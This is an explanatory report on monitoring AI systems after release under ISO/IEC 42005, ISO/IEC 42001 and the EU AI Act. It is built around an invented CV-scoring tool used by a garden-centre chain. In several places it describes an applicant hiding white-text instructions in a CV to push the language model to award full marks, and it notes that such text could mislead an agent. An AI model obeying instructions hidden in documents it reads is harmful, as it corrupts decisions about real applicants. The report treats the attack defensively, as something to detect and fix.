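# Continuous monitoring in AI impact assessment: vulnerabilities, misuse and ethical breaches

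## What an AI impact assessment is and why it continues after release

The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on the subject, defines an AI impact assessment as a formal, documented process in which an organisation considers how an AI system affects individuals, groups and societies (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2025). Companies that develop AI systems carry out these assessments, as do hospitals, employers and public bodies that use systems built by others. With the published standard, ISO (2025) recommends assessing systems from the design stage through the period after release and updating the assessments as needed.

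Those updates depend on continuous monitoring, which is measurement that an organisation runs or repeats for as long as a system is in use. *Information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "continuous" to mean that an organisation checks its controls and risks often enough to support its decisions about them. A quarterly check can count if a quarter is short enough for the harm in question.

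### What the assessment contains

In an invented example, a British chain of garden centres buys a tool that scores every CV from 0 to 100, and its recruiters phone the applicants who score above 60. The tool's vendor built it on a third company's large language model.

The published standard's table of contents (ISO, 2025) covers the system's purpose, the people it affects, its benefits and harms, the measures to address them, and approval. For the garden chain, the purpose is to shorten the list of applicants for assistant manager posts. The tool mainly affects the applicants, but also the recruiters and store managers who work with its results. Recruiters save time, and applicants hear back sooner. However, the tool may mark down gaps in employment, which the UK government warned in *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) can most disadvantage parents, carers, neurodivergent candidates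 and people with disabilities or long-term illness. The chain might address this by having a recruiter read every CV with a gap and by letting applicants ask for human review. It also has to consider how the tool could fail and how people could misuse it. Finally, the head of recruitment, who has the authority to sign, approves the assessment, sends it back for more work, or decides against the tool.

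A risk assessment examines many of the same issues as an impact assessment, but from a different starting point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two definitions of risk. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including opportunities. Safety standards define it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the first definition, the garden chain would ask whether the tool could expose it to a lawsuit or make it lose a good employee. In the impact assessment, it asks what happens to applicants who never get a call.

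The two assessments differ in emphasis. *The difference between AI impact and risk assessments?*, a newsletter post, quotes ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. Under that standard, the risk assessment also covers consequences for individuals and societies, and the organisation must consider the results of the impact assessment when carrying it out. The impact assessment is entirely about harm to applicants, which is only one of several inputs to the risk assessment.

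The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) describes algorithmic audits as outside scrutiny of a system or the processes around it, usually once the system is in use. An organisation can commission one as part of an impact assessment. In the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a bias audit covers a system's inputs and outputs, while a compliance audit covers whether an organisation has followed its own policies and the law. An auditor could confirm that the garden chain followed every step of its hiring policy without asking whether the chain should score CVs at all, which is a question for the impact assessment.

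### Why an assessment goes out of date

AI systems and the data they receive change after release. If the software company moves the CV tool to a newer language model, scores can shift overnight even though nobody at the garden chain has changed anything. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen language models with paired résumés, a method economists had earlier used on human employers. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview, across 24,024 paired postings per model. The direction of racial bias reversed between model generations. An employer that had checked for bias against one group could therefore find, after an update, that the tool now disadvantaged another.

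A system's inputs or performance can also change over time without any update, so that they differ from when its makers tested it. This is called drift. In an illustrative case from the UK government, an employer tests a job-advertising tool every three months and finds after a year that it has become worse at reaching software engineers, because a new skill has spread through the profession that was not in the training data.

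People also find new uses for a tool. The garden chain's head office might start running existing employees' CVs through it to decide on promotions, a use that nobody assessed. Applicants may also learn to copy the wording of the job advert into their CVs. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists both new uses and users changing their behaviour in response to a system's outputs among the limits of testing before release. The Australian Government, in *Understand your impact*, advises organisations to check again whenever they expand their use of AI or when it might influence hiring.

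Tests before release miss some problems even when the system doesn't change and users follow the rules. The software company may have tested the CV tool on office workers, while the garden chain's applicants include seasonal staff with fifteen short jobs each, whom the tool scores as unreliable. Small differences in setting can matter a good deal. Most of the studies reviewed in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that language models favour women, but one found that ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job adverts in its judgements of candidates. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on how an employer words the advert, and no supplier can test every advert in advance. Testing is harder still for AI agents, which take actions by themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that their surroundings can change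 unpredictably even within a single session.

A reassessment trigger is a change or event that calls for a fresh look at the assessment. In its draft, ISO asks organisations to reassess before they make such a change, which works for planned updates. Only monitoring will catch drift, or a head office finding a second use for the scores, because nobody announces them.

### Three kinds of trouble, three kinds of signal

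A vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system that an attacker can exploit. For example, an applicant might use white text on a white background in a CV to instruct the language model to award full marks. Evidence of vulnerabilities comes from security reports, often by outside researchers, and from attack logs, which record odd inputs, blocked requests and failed logins.

Misuse can be innocent or malicious. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is unintended use that can result from readily predictable behaviour of the system's intended users. For example, a busy recruiter using a CV-screening tool might reject everyone who scores below 60 without opening their CVs. For ISO, predictable behaviour includes that of children, elderly people and people with disabilities, so a designer cannot assume an ideal user. The EU's legal definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, also covers interaction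 with other AI systems. Malicious misuse is deliberate use of a system to cause harm or break the law, as when an employee uses the CV tool to collect home addresses for a fraud. Both forms show up in usage patterns, such as the recruiter's two-second decisions or the employee's download of four thousand files on a Sunday night.

An ethical breach here means conduct or output that violates people's rights or an organisation's stated principles. The term has no fixed legal meaning, and discrimination is the standard example. To detect discrimination, an organisation has to compare outcomes by group. For a hiring tool, this means comparing the share of female applicants it puts forward with the share of male applicants, and doing the same for older and younger applicants. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) applies this kind of comparison, which the hiring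 industry calls "adverse impact" analysis, to language models and to a hiring model already in commercial use.

Complaints provide information that metrics leave out. The UK government advises employers to let applicants describe a problem, rate its severity and report whether it stopped their application. Applicants can only do that if they know that the employer uses AI, so this form of monitoring depends on disclosure.

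None of these signals can replace another. The garden chain's security log could show no problems while the chain rejected most of the qualified women who applied, and hiring rates by sex would not show that a file had been stolen.

### The monitoring loop

Organisations need a fixed procedure for deciding how to act on a signal. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* has one for security and privacy: staff monitor the system, assess whether its controls work, respond to what they find, report to management, and use the results to decide whether the system may keep running. The procedure for an impact assessment has six steps and returns to the first after the last.

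1. Predicted harm. The garden chain writes in its assessment that the tool may put forward fewer women than men with similar records.
2. Signal. Every month it counts the share of each sex that scores above 60.
3. Threshold. It decides in advance to investigate if the women's rate falls below 80% of the men's. In March, 500 men and 300 women apply. The tool puts forward 150 men (30%) and 63 women (21%). Since 21 divided by 30 is 0.70, the figure is under the threshold.
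4. Investigation. The chain and the software company look for the cause, and find that a February update gave more weight to unbroken employment.
5. Corrective action, which means a fix, restriction, withdrawal or shutdown in response to what monitoring found. The software company restores the earlier version, and recruiters read the CVs of the people whom the tool turned down in March.
6. Revised assessment. The chain adds career gaps to its list of known harms and requires a test of group outcomes before every future update. It now has a new prediction to monitor.

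The threshold is hard to set because chance alone can produce a gap. If the tool treated equally qualified men and women alike, a gap as wide as the March one would still appear roughly once in 200 months. With a tenth of the applicants, 50 men and 30 women, a similar gap would appear in about one month in three. A small employer that investigates every dip will soon stop investigating, but waiting for certainty may take years. It can pool several months of data, which delays the answer, or pool its data with other customers of the same tool, which makes the answer less specific to its own applicants. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) places alert thresholds in the stage at which an organisation sets its objectives, and the escalation path and the staff responsible for anomalies in the deployment stage. Setting thresholds early is sensible because managers who have already seen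 the figures can easily choose a threshold that gives the result they want.

How often to repeat the cycle is also a matter of judgement. In the UK government's illustrative cases, suppliers repeat bias audits every six months, and in one case after major updates as well. The audits after updates matter because, without them, a bad update released the day after a scheduled audit could affect applicants for half a year.

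The loop also starts from a predicted harm, so it can miss harms that nobody thought of and set a threshold for. The same British guidance says that testing will not find every possible harm, and recommends feedback from users and applicants as a supplement. For unpredicted harms, though, a complaint may well be the first signal.

Laws and codes require some findings to be reported to an authority. A malfunction or other event grave enough to require such a report is called a serious incident. The EU's definition, as the European Commission reproduces it, includes deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by a CV-screening tool could therefore qualify, even if the software never crashed.

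### Who knows what

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. Here the software company is the provider and the garden chain is the deployer. Post-market monitoring is the EU term for the provider's collection and analysis of data on a system after its sale or first use.

The provider has the training data, test results, version history and security reports, and can compare many customers. The deployer knows who applied, who got the job, how recruiters treat the scores and who complained. Someone would need the garden chain's records to find out that women do worse, and the software company's records to find out why. The explanation may also require records from the firm that trained the language model, which can change the model that both companies rely on.

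Health care has the same division. According to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), developers track drift and system stability, while the organisations that adopt a product monitor clinical or user safety. The paper also warns that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations, and that privacy is one obstacle to removing them. In recruitment, the UK government expects the supplier to set up performance tests during a pilot unless the employer has its own technical staff. This is practical, but it leaves the checking to the supplier, which has the most to lose from a bad result. An employer would benefit from a contract that states which performance figures it will receive, how soon the supplier will report a fault, and who can switch the tool off.

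### Standards, guidance, requirements and laws

How much of this an organisation must do depends on the kind of document it comes from. A standard is an agreed way of doing things. ISO describes its standards as voluntary, and national laws take precedence over them. A standard becomes binding when a contract or law adopts it.

ISO's drafting rules reserve "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations, "may" for permission and "can" for possibility. ISO/IEC 42005 offers guidance, so its advice on impact assessments uses "should". Even a "shall" binds only an organisation that has adopted the standard or promised to follow it. However, Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for the German standardisation body KAN, caution that judges and contractual partners may still expect a company to have known and followed a standard's non-binding parts.

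The garden chain can choose whether to follow ISO/IEC 42005, but it must comply with the Equality Act 2010, Britain's anti-discrimination law. In New York City it would also need a bias audit under Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools. Governments often reserve the heavier duties for certain categories of AI. The US federal government uses the term "high-impact AI" for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties short of a ban on categories of AI it calls "high-risk". These include employment tools, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU has postponed the duties for that group until 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Slovenian regulator.

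## The international standards ISO/IEC 42005 and 42001

ISO publishes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and two of them are directly relevant to monitoring. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on AI impact assessments. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. Companies can be certified as meeting these requirements.

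### Whether ISO/IEC 42005 requires monitoring

Some vendors describe ISO/IEC 42005 as stricter than it is. *Understanding ISO/IEC 42005* (2025), a guide from the AI security company Prompt Security, describes the standard as "requiring continuous monitoring" of risks that include vulnerabilities, misuse and ethical breaches. The same page advertises the company's real-time monitoring platform. Captain Compliance, another vendor, lists "Continuous Monitoring" as one of ten steps in the standard.

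The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), phrases its guidance with "should", so it makes recommendations rather than requirements. It defines nine terms of its own, including "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but not "vulnerability" or "ethical breach", and borrows others from two earlier AI standards.

Few people can check such claims against the full text, because ISO sells the standard for 181 Swiss francs and the free preview of the final draft ends after clause 5.6. Many readers therefore depend on commentary, which tends to make the advice sound firmer. In *A New Blueprint for Legal and Commercial Leaders*, the law firm CMS writes that reassessment "is required" after a change in intended use or in the law, but in the draft the organisation "should consider reassessment". CMS correctly notes that ISO/IEC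 42005 does not require certification.

### When to reassess

Under Clause 5.4, the organisation should decide when to carry out assessments, how thorough they need to be, and when it can reuse or revise an old one. Laws, contracts, the system's level of risk and customers' expectations can all affect these decisions. The clause sets no fixed interval between assessments, but it lists changes after which the organisation should consider reassessment. The table gives the full list, with invented examples for the garden chain and its CV tool.

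| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use, including the users | Store managers start using the scores alongside recruiters |
| Customer expectations | Several employers ask the software company to explain individual scores |
| Data | The software company adds seasonal workers' CVs to its training data |
| Complexity or type of system | The tool starts to interview applicants by chat |
| Performance | High scores no longer go with success at interview |
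| Operational environment | Applications start to arrive through a jobs site that reformats CVs |
| Legal requirements | A new law gives applicants a right to an explanation |
| Contractual obligations | The language model's supplier changes its terms on keeping data |
| Internal policies | The board sets a target for women in management |
| Interested parties | A trade union begins to represent store staff |
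| Locations and sectors | The chain plans to open shops in Ireland |

Every item on the list is a change, so the list misses newly discovered problems that were there all along. For example, a security researcher might show that hidden white text in a CV has been able to fool the tool since its first day. Only people's knowledge of the tool would have changed, not the tool, its users or the law. A run of complaints from applicants may also reveal an old problem. ISO/IEC presents the list as open-ended, so an organisation can add security reports, incidents and complaints, and would be wise to do so.

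Performance is the item that depends most on monitoring. The garden chain can learn about a new law from its solicitor, but it won't know that the scores have become less useful unless someone compares them with interview results. Clause 5.4 therefore presupposes some measurement but doesn't require it.

The advice to reassess before making a change covers both the risk assessment and the impact assessment, but following it requires notice. If the language model's supplier can replace the model overnight, neither the software company nor the garden chain can reassess beforehand. A contract could give them thirty days' warning, or the right to stay on the old version while they run their tests. Reassessment is needed even when the change looks small because, according to a note to clause 5.5, a change to one component can alter the effects of the whole system.

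Organisations may also sort their systems first and carry out a full assessment only for those they consider high-risk. In that case they should write down what "high-risk" means, and they can use a shorter assessment to decide which systems qualify. A system rated low-risk may then get little monitoring, so nobody collects the evidence that would show the rating was wrong.

### Responsibilities and thresholds

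Under clause 5.6, an organisation should assign responsibility for the impact assessment and tell its staff who has it. The draft gives seven examples of tasks to assign: setting the scope, providing resources, keeping documents available, talking to the people and departments concerned, passing on the results, setting up approval and escalation, and making the assessment available to management reviews. Monitoring the system after release is not among them. The list is only illustrative, but an organisation that copied it might leave nobody responsible for that monitoring.

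The draft also advises choosing people with the right experience and access to the necessary information. Only the software company can see the tool's version history, so the garden chain needs a named contact there who will answer its questions.

The title of Clause 5.7 refers to thresholds for sensitive uses, restricted uses and impact scales. These are a different type of threshold from the garden chain's, which triggers an investigation when the women's rate falls below 80% of the men's. In the draft, a sensitive use is one that can have a significant adverse impact on people, and a restricted use is one that laws, policies or contracts constrain. According to CMS, organisations should base the clause's thresholds on the law, stakeholders' expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art, and document what happens when a use crosses one. *ISO/IEC 42005*, a commentary by the testing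 company Nemko, likewise describes thresholds that trigger a more detailed assessment.

On both accounts, clause 5.7 is a way of sorting uses by how closely to examine them. Scoring job applicants would surely count as sensitive, since a low score can cost someone a job. But the garden chain can't work out from that classification whether it should investigate at 80%, 85% or 90%.

### Monitoring and review

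Clause 5.12, "Monitoring and review", is the closest to the vendors' claim, but commentators differ on what it covers. CMS describes ongoing monitoring and periodic review that keep *assessments* current and effective. Nemko describes continuous monitoring of deployed *systems* to find new impacts and check whether the organisation's safeguards work. A company could keep an assessment current by rereading it once a year, whereas monitoring the system requires data from live use.

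Nemko's account deserves some caution because it dates the standard to April 2025, a month early, and Nemko sells help with implementing the standard. However, its word "recommends" fits the draft better than CMS's frequent "must". Both commentaries are compatible with ISO's recommendation to keep assessments up to date after release.

Clause 5.12 is too short to contain a detailed method, whatever its exact wording. In the contents list of ISO/IEC's published edition (2025), it starts on page 8 and the next clause starts on page 9, which leaves too little space for advice on sample sizes, alert levels or what to do when two signals conflict. Practitioners have complained to NIST that standards for monitoring are lacking.

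Clause 6.8.3, on system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse, is also brief, at less than a page, while the clause on benefits and harms is about three pages long. The trade body techUK says in *Why consider AI system impact assessments* that the guidance includes an analysis of systemic failures and misuse scenarios. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which presents an audit method for AI projects, also lists unintended use and misuse among the standard's topics. The sample template in the draft has one entry each for the impact of a failure and the impact of misuse.

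These entries belong to the written assessment, so they record what might go wrong. They become useful for monitoring when someone turns them into something countable. For example, if the garden chain writes that recruiters may reject people without opening their CVs, it can start counting unopened CVs. An entry such as "users may over-rely on the tool" is too vague to be counted.

### Foreseeable misuse and outside attackers

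The definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse depends on "intended users". In ISO/IEC's draft, these are the groups of people or information systems that the makers designed the AI system for. The CV tool's intended users are recruiters, so rejecting applicants without opening their CVs fits the definition of misuse well.

An applicant who hides instructions in white text fits the definition less easily. The trick is predictable, but the software company designed the tool for recruiters, and the applicant only submits a document. A criminal who breaks into the company's servers is even further from being an intended user. On a strict reading, an assessor could leave out both cases and still claim to have covered all reasonably foreseeable misuse.

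The definition can also be read more loosely. One note to it refers to the behaviour of "all types of users", although the examples given, such as children and elderly people, are not typical attackers. Another note states that definitions vary between fields. The definition also doesn't mention motive, so it may cover a recruiter with authorised access who downloads home addresses to commit fraud, if that behaviour is readily predictable.

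The gap probably comes from the origin of the wording. ISO and IEC adapted it from Guide 51, their guide to safety in standards, replacing "a product or system" with "an AI system". In product safety, a typical case of misuse is someone standing on a chair to change a light bulb. The chair's manufacturer has to consider careless customers but has little reason to consider attackers.

AI agents make the boundary harder to draw. Since an information system can be an intended user, an agent that passes CVs to the scoring tool could be one. If a malicious outsider hides text in a CV that makes the agent misbehave, the misuse still comes from an intended user. The draft does not settle such a case.

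*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) explains that, under a similar term in the proposed EU AI Act, providers need not include the risks of unforeseeable misuse. The argument for keeping the duty this narrow is that providers are then responsible only for risks they can control and have more legal certainty. But this doesn't justify ignoring hidden text, because the software company can foresee it and could control it by removing invisible text before the tool reads a CV.

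An assessor who wants to include attackers can use the draft's term "unintended use", which covers any use for which the makers did not design the system, no matter who is responsible. The published standard has a separate clause for such uses, 6.3.5, where the garden chain could record hidden instructions and stolen passwords. The chain could then use Annex D to coordinate this part of the assessment with a security impact assessment.

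### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), sets firmer duties than ISO/IEC 42005, using "shall" for what an organisation has to do to conform. Its definition of an impact assessment is also more demanding, because the organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses the impacts on people, whereas under ISO/IEC 42005 it considers them.

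Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to define a process for impact assessments. Each assessment must determine how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, taking into account the technical and social setting and the local law. The organisation must document the result but can decide whether to show it to the people concerned. Unlike the guidance in ISO/IEC 42005, the clause does not limit foreseeable misuse to intended users, and the standard's 26 definitions do not include the term, so an auditor could reasonably ask about outside attackers.

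Clause 8.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers the impact assessment again, this time as part of operation. NIST compared its own AI risk framework with the final draft of the standard and matched clause 8.4, along with the two clauses on risk, to an item on ongoing monitoring and periodic review. That item includes deciding how often reviews take place. So the impact assessment is part of running the system as well as planning it, but the organisation decides how often to do it.

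The general duty to monitor is in clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, "Monitoring, measurement, analysis and evaluation". The standard follows a common structure that ISO/IEC (2021) drew up for management-system standards, with identical clause numbers, titles and core text. The information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 has the same structure, and its clause 9.1 begins with a duty to determine "what needs to be monitored and measured", as quoted by the compliance website High Table. If ISO/IEC 42001 keeps the common text, as its introduction indicates, the organisation must monitor but chooses what to monitor.

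That choice is wide. ISO/IEC 42001 defines monitoring as "determining the status of a system, a process or an activity", which an annual check could satisfy. It also uses "performance" for the results of both AI systems and the management system itself, so the term covers the share of staff who have completed their AI training as well as the share of women whom the CV tool puts forward. An organisation could fill most of its dashboard with figures about the management system. Thamer James' consultant's guide, *ISO42001 AI System Monitoring* (2025), recommends measuring fairness as well as technical performance, and monitoring high-risk systems live where possible. These are his best practices and go further than the clause.

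Clause 10.2 covers nonconformity and corrective action. ISO defines a nonconformity as a failure to fulfil a requirement, and corrective action as action that removes the cause and prevents the failure from happening again. By this definition, restoring the earlier version of the CV tool in March was not enough, because the next update could bring the problem back. The garden chain also needed its new rule that the software company tests group outcomes before every update.

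Annex A sets out more specific measures, with 38 controls under nine objectives, according to RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*. Group A.5 covers impact assessments. ISMS.online's *What Is ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.5*, a vendor's commentary, stresses keeping the results so that an organisation can answer later inquiries and compare new assessments with old ones. This comparison matters for monitoring because drift in the results cannot be detected without the earlier figures.

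Control A.6.2.6 covers operation and monitoring. According to Aviso Consultancy's *AI system operation and monitoring*, an organisation should define and document at least system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. This minimum does not explicitly mention discrimination or attacks. Event logging, covered in A.6.2.8, provides evidence for investigating either. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *Implementation of 42001* note that the life-cycle controls set requirements for the process but leave many details undefined.

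Control A.8.4 covers how companies communicate incidents. ISMS.online's *A.8.4 Communication of Incidents* calls for early, clear communication backed by documented evidence, and warns that companies that fail to do this risk penalties and lost credibility. ISMS.online sells compliance software, but its advice to communicate early is sound, because the garden chain cannot stop relying on faulty scores until the software company tells it about the fault.

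*TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the logistics company TVS SCS UK applied ISO/IEC 42001 to an internal AI assistant, building on its existing information security system. The company periodically assesses risks by likelihood and impact. Its monitoring system, still in development at the time, counted questions by department, job title, individual user and type. The company saw these figures as a starting point for later performance and safety measures. Usage figures are easy to collect and can reveal odd behaviour, but they would not show that an assistant gives worse answers to some people than to others.

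### What a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 is spreading as a basis for certification. The European standards body CEN approved the text without changes on 13 March 2026 and set September 2026 as the deadline for standards bodies in 34 countries, including the UK, to adopt it (EN ISO/IEC 42001, 2026). The standard remains voluntary. Certifiers include BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV. To get a certificate, an organisation works through the requirements in the main clauses and then puts the appropriate Annex A controls in place, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*.

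A certificate shows that an outside auditor examined the management system and found that it met the requirements. This has some value because it means somebody is responsible for the system, the organisation has a documented process for assessing impacts, and managers have to review how things are going. A company with none of these is unlikely to notice that its tool has started to reject more women.

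But a certificate is not a test result for any particular AI system. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and designated managers approve the risks that remain. The software company might measure a gap between men and women, judge it lawful and acceptable, record the decision and keep its certificate. An audit of the company's process does not show that its judgement was right.

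An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not cover the product a customer is buying, because clause 4.3 lets the organisation decide which parts of its business the management system includes. The organisation can also exclude Annex A controls if it justifies this in a "statement of applicability", for instance because its own risk assessment found a control unnecessary. In SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, Matt Davies, the compliance company's product chief, says he regularly sees half of Annex A marked "not applicable" with no evidence, and that this is the first thing an auditor checks. This is a vendor's impression without figures, but it suggests that companies overuse exclusions and that auditors have a good chance of catching them.

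The garden chain should therefore ask the software company for the scope of its certificate and its statement of applicability, and check that the scope lists the CV tool and the statement lists control A.6.2.6. It should ask before signing the contract, because the standard requires the company to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". Even if both are listed, the certificate would not cover the chain's own recruiters, because it concerns how the software company manages its AI.

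### A monitoring plan for the CV tool

The garden chain can use the two standards to draw up a plan, but it has to work out the plan's content itself. The numbers below are examples and come from neither standard.

| Problem | Signal | Threshold | Owner | Response time | Relevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability: hidden instructions in CVs | Rise in a CV's score caused by its hidden text | 10 points on any CV | Security lead, software company | Warn customers within 4 hours; fix within 7 days | 42005: 6.3.5. 42001: A.6.2.6, A.6.2.8, A.8.4 |
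| Misuse: rejecting applicants unread | Rejected CVs that the recruiter never opened | More than 5 per recruiter in a week | Head of recruitment, garden chain | Speak to the recruiter within 2 working days; reread the CVs within 5 | 42005: 6.8.3. 42001: 6.1.4, 9.1 |
| Ethical breach: putting forward too few women | Women's rate as a share of the men's, each month | Below 80% | Compliance manager, garden chain | Start investigating within 5 working days; suspend the scores if there is no explanation after 15 | 42005: 5.4, 5.12. 42001: 9.1, 10.2 |

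Hidden text in a CV may not be an attack, because some templates contain invisible labels that the applicant may not know about. The software company therefore scores each suspicious CV twice, with and without the hidden text, and acts only if the text raises the score substantially. Once it finds a real case, it should search its logs for earlier ones. If it has kept only the final scores and deleted the files, it cannot tell how many applicants got an interview by using hidden text.

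The count of unopened CVs is easy to collect, but recruiters who know about it can get around it by opening each file for a second. The head of recruitment could therefore reread a few rejected CVs each month and ask why the recruiter turned those people down. This takes more time but, unlike the count, it tests whether recruiters are using their judgement.

To compare women and men, the chain has to know applicants' sex, probably from a voluntary form that some people will leave blank. With 500 men and 300 women applying each month, as in March, a tool that treated both groups alike would still fall below the 80% line by chance about once in two years. If the tool put women forward at 75% of the men's rate, the chain would detect this from one month's count about seven times in ten. Pooling three months of data would make false alarms very rare but delay the warning. For a tool that decides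 who gets a phone call, a monthly check seems worth a false alarm every two years.

The compliance manager owns this check because the head of recruitment approved the tool and may be reluctant to find fault with it. The response time also needs care because it is measured from the monthly count. If a bad update arrives on the first of the month, the chain will not see the result until the month ends, and the investigation may start a week later. Applicants could face five weeks of unfair scores even if everyone meets their deadlines. Testing each update before release, as the chain decided to do after March, would prevent much of that delay.

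If the chain also adopts ISO/IEC 42001, it should word the threshold in its policy carefully. A rule that the women's rate must never fall below 80% would make every chance dip a nonconformity, and staff would soon treat corrective action as paperwork. The policy could instead require the compliance manager to investigate every fall below 80%. The nonconformity would then be a failure to investigate, which an auditor can check for in the records.

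## The EU AI Act's monitoring rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems less choice about what to monitor than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets organisations decide for themselves. Providers must collect evidence that their systems still meet the Act's requirements, and must report serious incidents to a national authority. Deployers must monitor the systems they use and pass on what they find.

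A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and handling emergency calls. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys, and certain AI systems that keep such products safe also count as high-risk. EU lawmakers postponed the main duties for both groups in July 2026, so companies are still preparing for most of these rules.

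### What Article 72 asks of providers

The European Commission's *Article 72*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, first requires providers to set up and document a post-market monitoring system. The monitoring must be in proportion to the technology and its risks. A company whose software scores thousands of loan applicants a week would need more frequent checks than one whose software scores a few dozen. The article sets no intervals, sample sizes or alert thresholds, so the provider has to choose them.

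The provider must collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" for as long as the system exists, so a help desk that waits for complaints would not be enough. The data can come from deployers or other sources, but Article 72 gives the provider no clear right to a deployer's records. A provider that wants approval rates by group, for example, should therefore ask for them in the contract. Police and other law enforcement bodies can withhold sensitive operational data.

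These data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies with the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III. Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act therefore specifies what to monitor more firmly than ISO/IEC 42001 does, and its scope includes vulnerabilities, misuse and discrimination. It also defines misuse more broadly than ISO does. In the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, reasonably foreseeable misuse can result from any "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", and the definition doesn't mention intended users. It would cover a loan applicant hiding instructions in an uploaded payslip.

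Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. Suppose a bank uses one model to estimate applicants' incomes and feeds the result into a credit-scoring system from another company. If an update makes the first model underestimate the incomes of self-employed people, their credit scores will fall even though the scoring system has not changed. The scoring system's provider would miss the problem if it tested only its own software.

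Finally, the provider must base its monitoring on a written plan and include the plan in the technical documentation, the file that authorities use to check whether a system complies. The same file must give the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends it to be used, which provides a baseline for monitoring. For example, if the file gives an error rate of 6% for applicants under 25 and the rate in use is 11%, the provider has a specific difference to explain.

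Banks and insurers that already have a monitoring system under EU financial law can build these elements into it, provided that the result protects people equally well.

### Logs, deployers and corrective action

Much of the evidence will come from logs, the records that a high-risk system must generate automatically. Providers must keep the logs under their control, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* notes, and deployers must keep theirs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Who holds the logs therefore depends on where the software runs. If the bank uses the scoring system through the provider's cloud service, the provider may have all of them.

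Some harms take more than six months to discover. A person who learns in October that a bank treated others better in February may complain after the bank has deleted the logs. However, banks must keep their logs with the records that financial law requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

Article 26 also obliges deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions require a bank to compare approval rates by age every month, the bank has to do so. If they cover only server errors, the bank could argue that monitoring those errors fulfils its duty.

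If a deployer has reason to think that a system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. If it has identified a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. For banks, complying with the governance rules in financial law counts as fulfilling the monitoring duty. Because this exception refers only to monitoring, a bank should assume that it still has to warn others and suspend use of the system.

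Deployers may not be ready for this. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, a consultant who helps deployers prepare describes a common belief that monitoring is the vendor's job. The consultant repeatedly finds that companies lack some of the evidence they would need to show how they use, monitor and log each system and how they escalate problems. This is one person's experience, but it fits the example of the garden chain and its software supplier, where knowledge was divided and each side could easily assume the other was checking.

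Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to believe its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported it, and inform the authorities. These duties apply even if no one has been harmed, so a security flaw that no attacker has used yet could require action under Article 20 without being a serious incident.

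Under Article 25, a deployer can take on the provider's duties unintentionally by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying it. A bank that rebuilds a purchased scoring model around its own data might then need its own monitoring plan. The original provider must share documentation and known failure modes with the new provider, unless it had ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Providers also need written agreements with the suppliers of their models and components. Failing to meet either duty has been a finable breach under the Act since the 2026 amendment.

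### What Article 73 requires providers to report

The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

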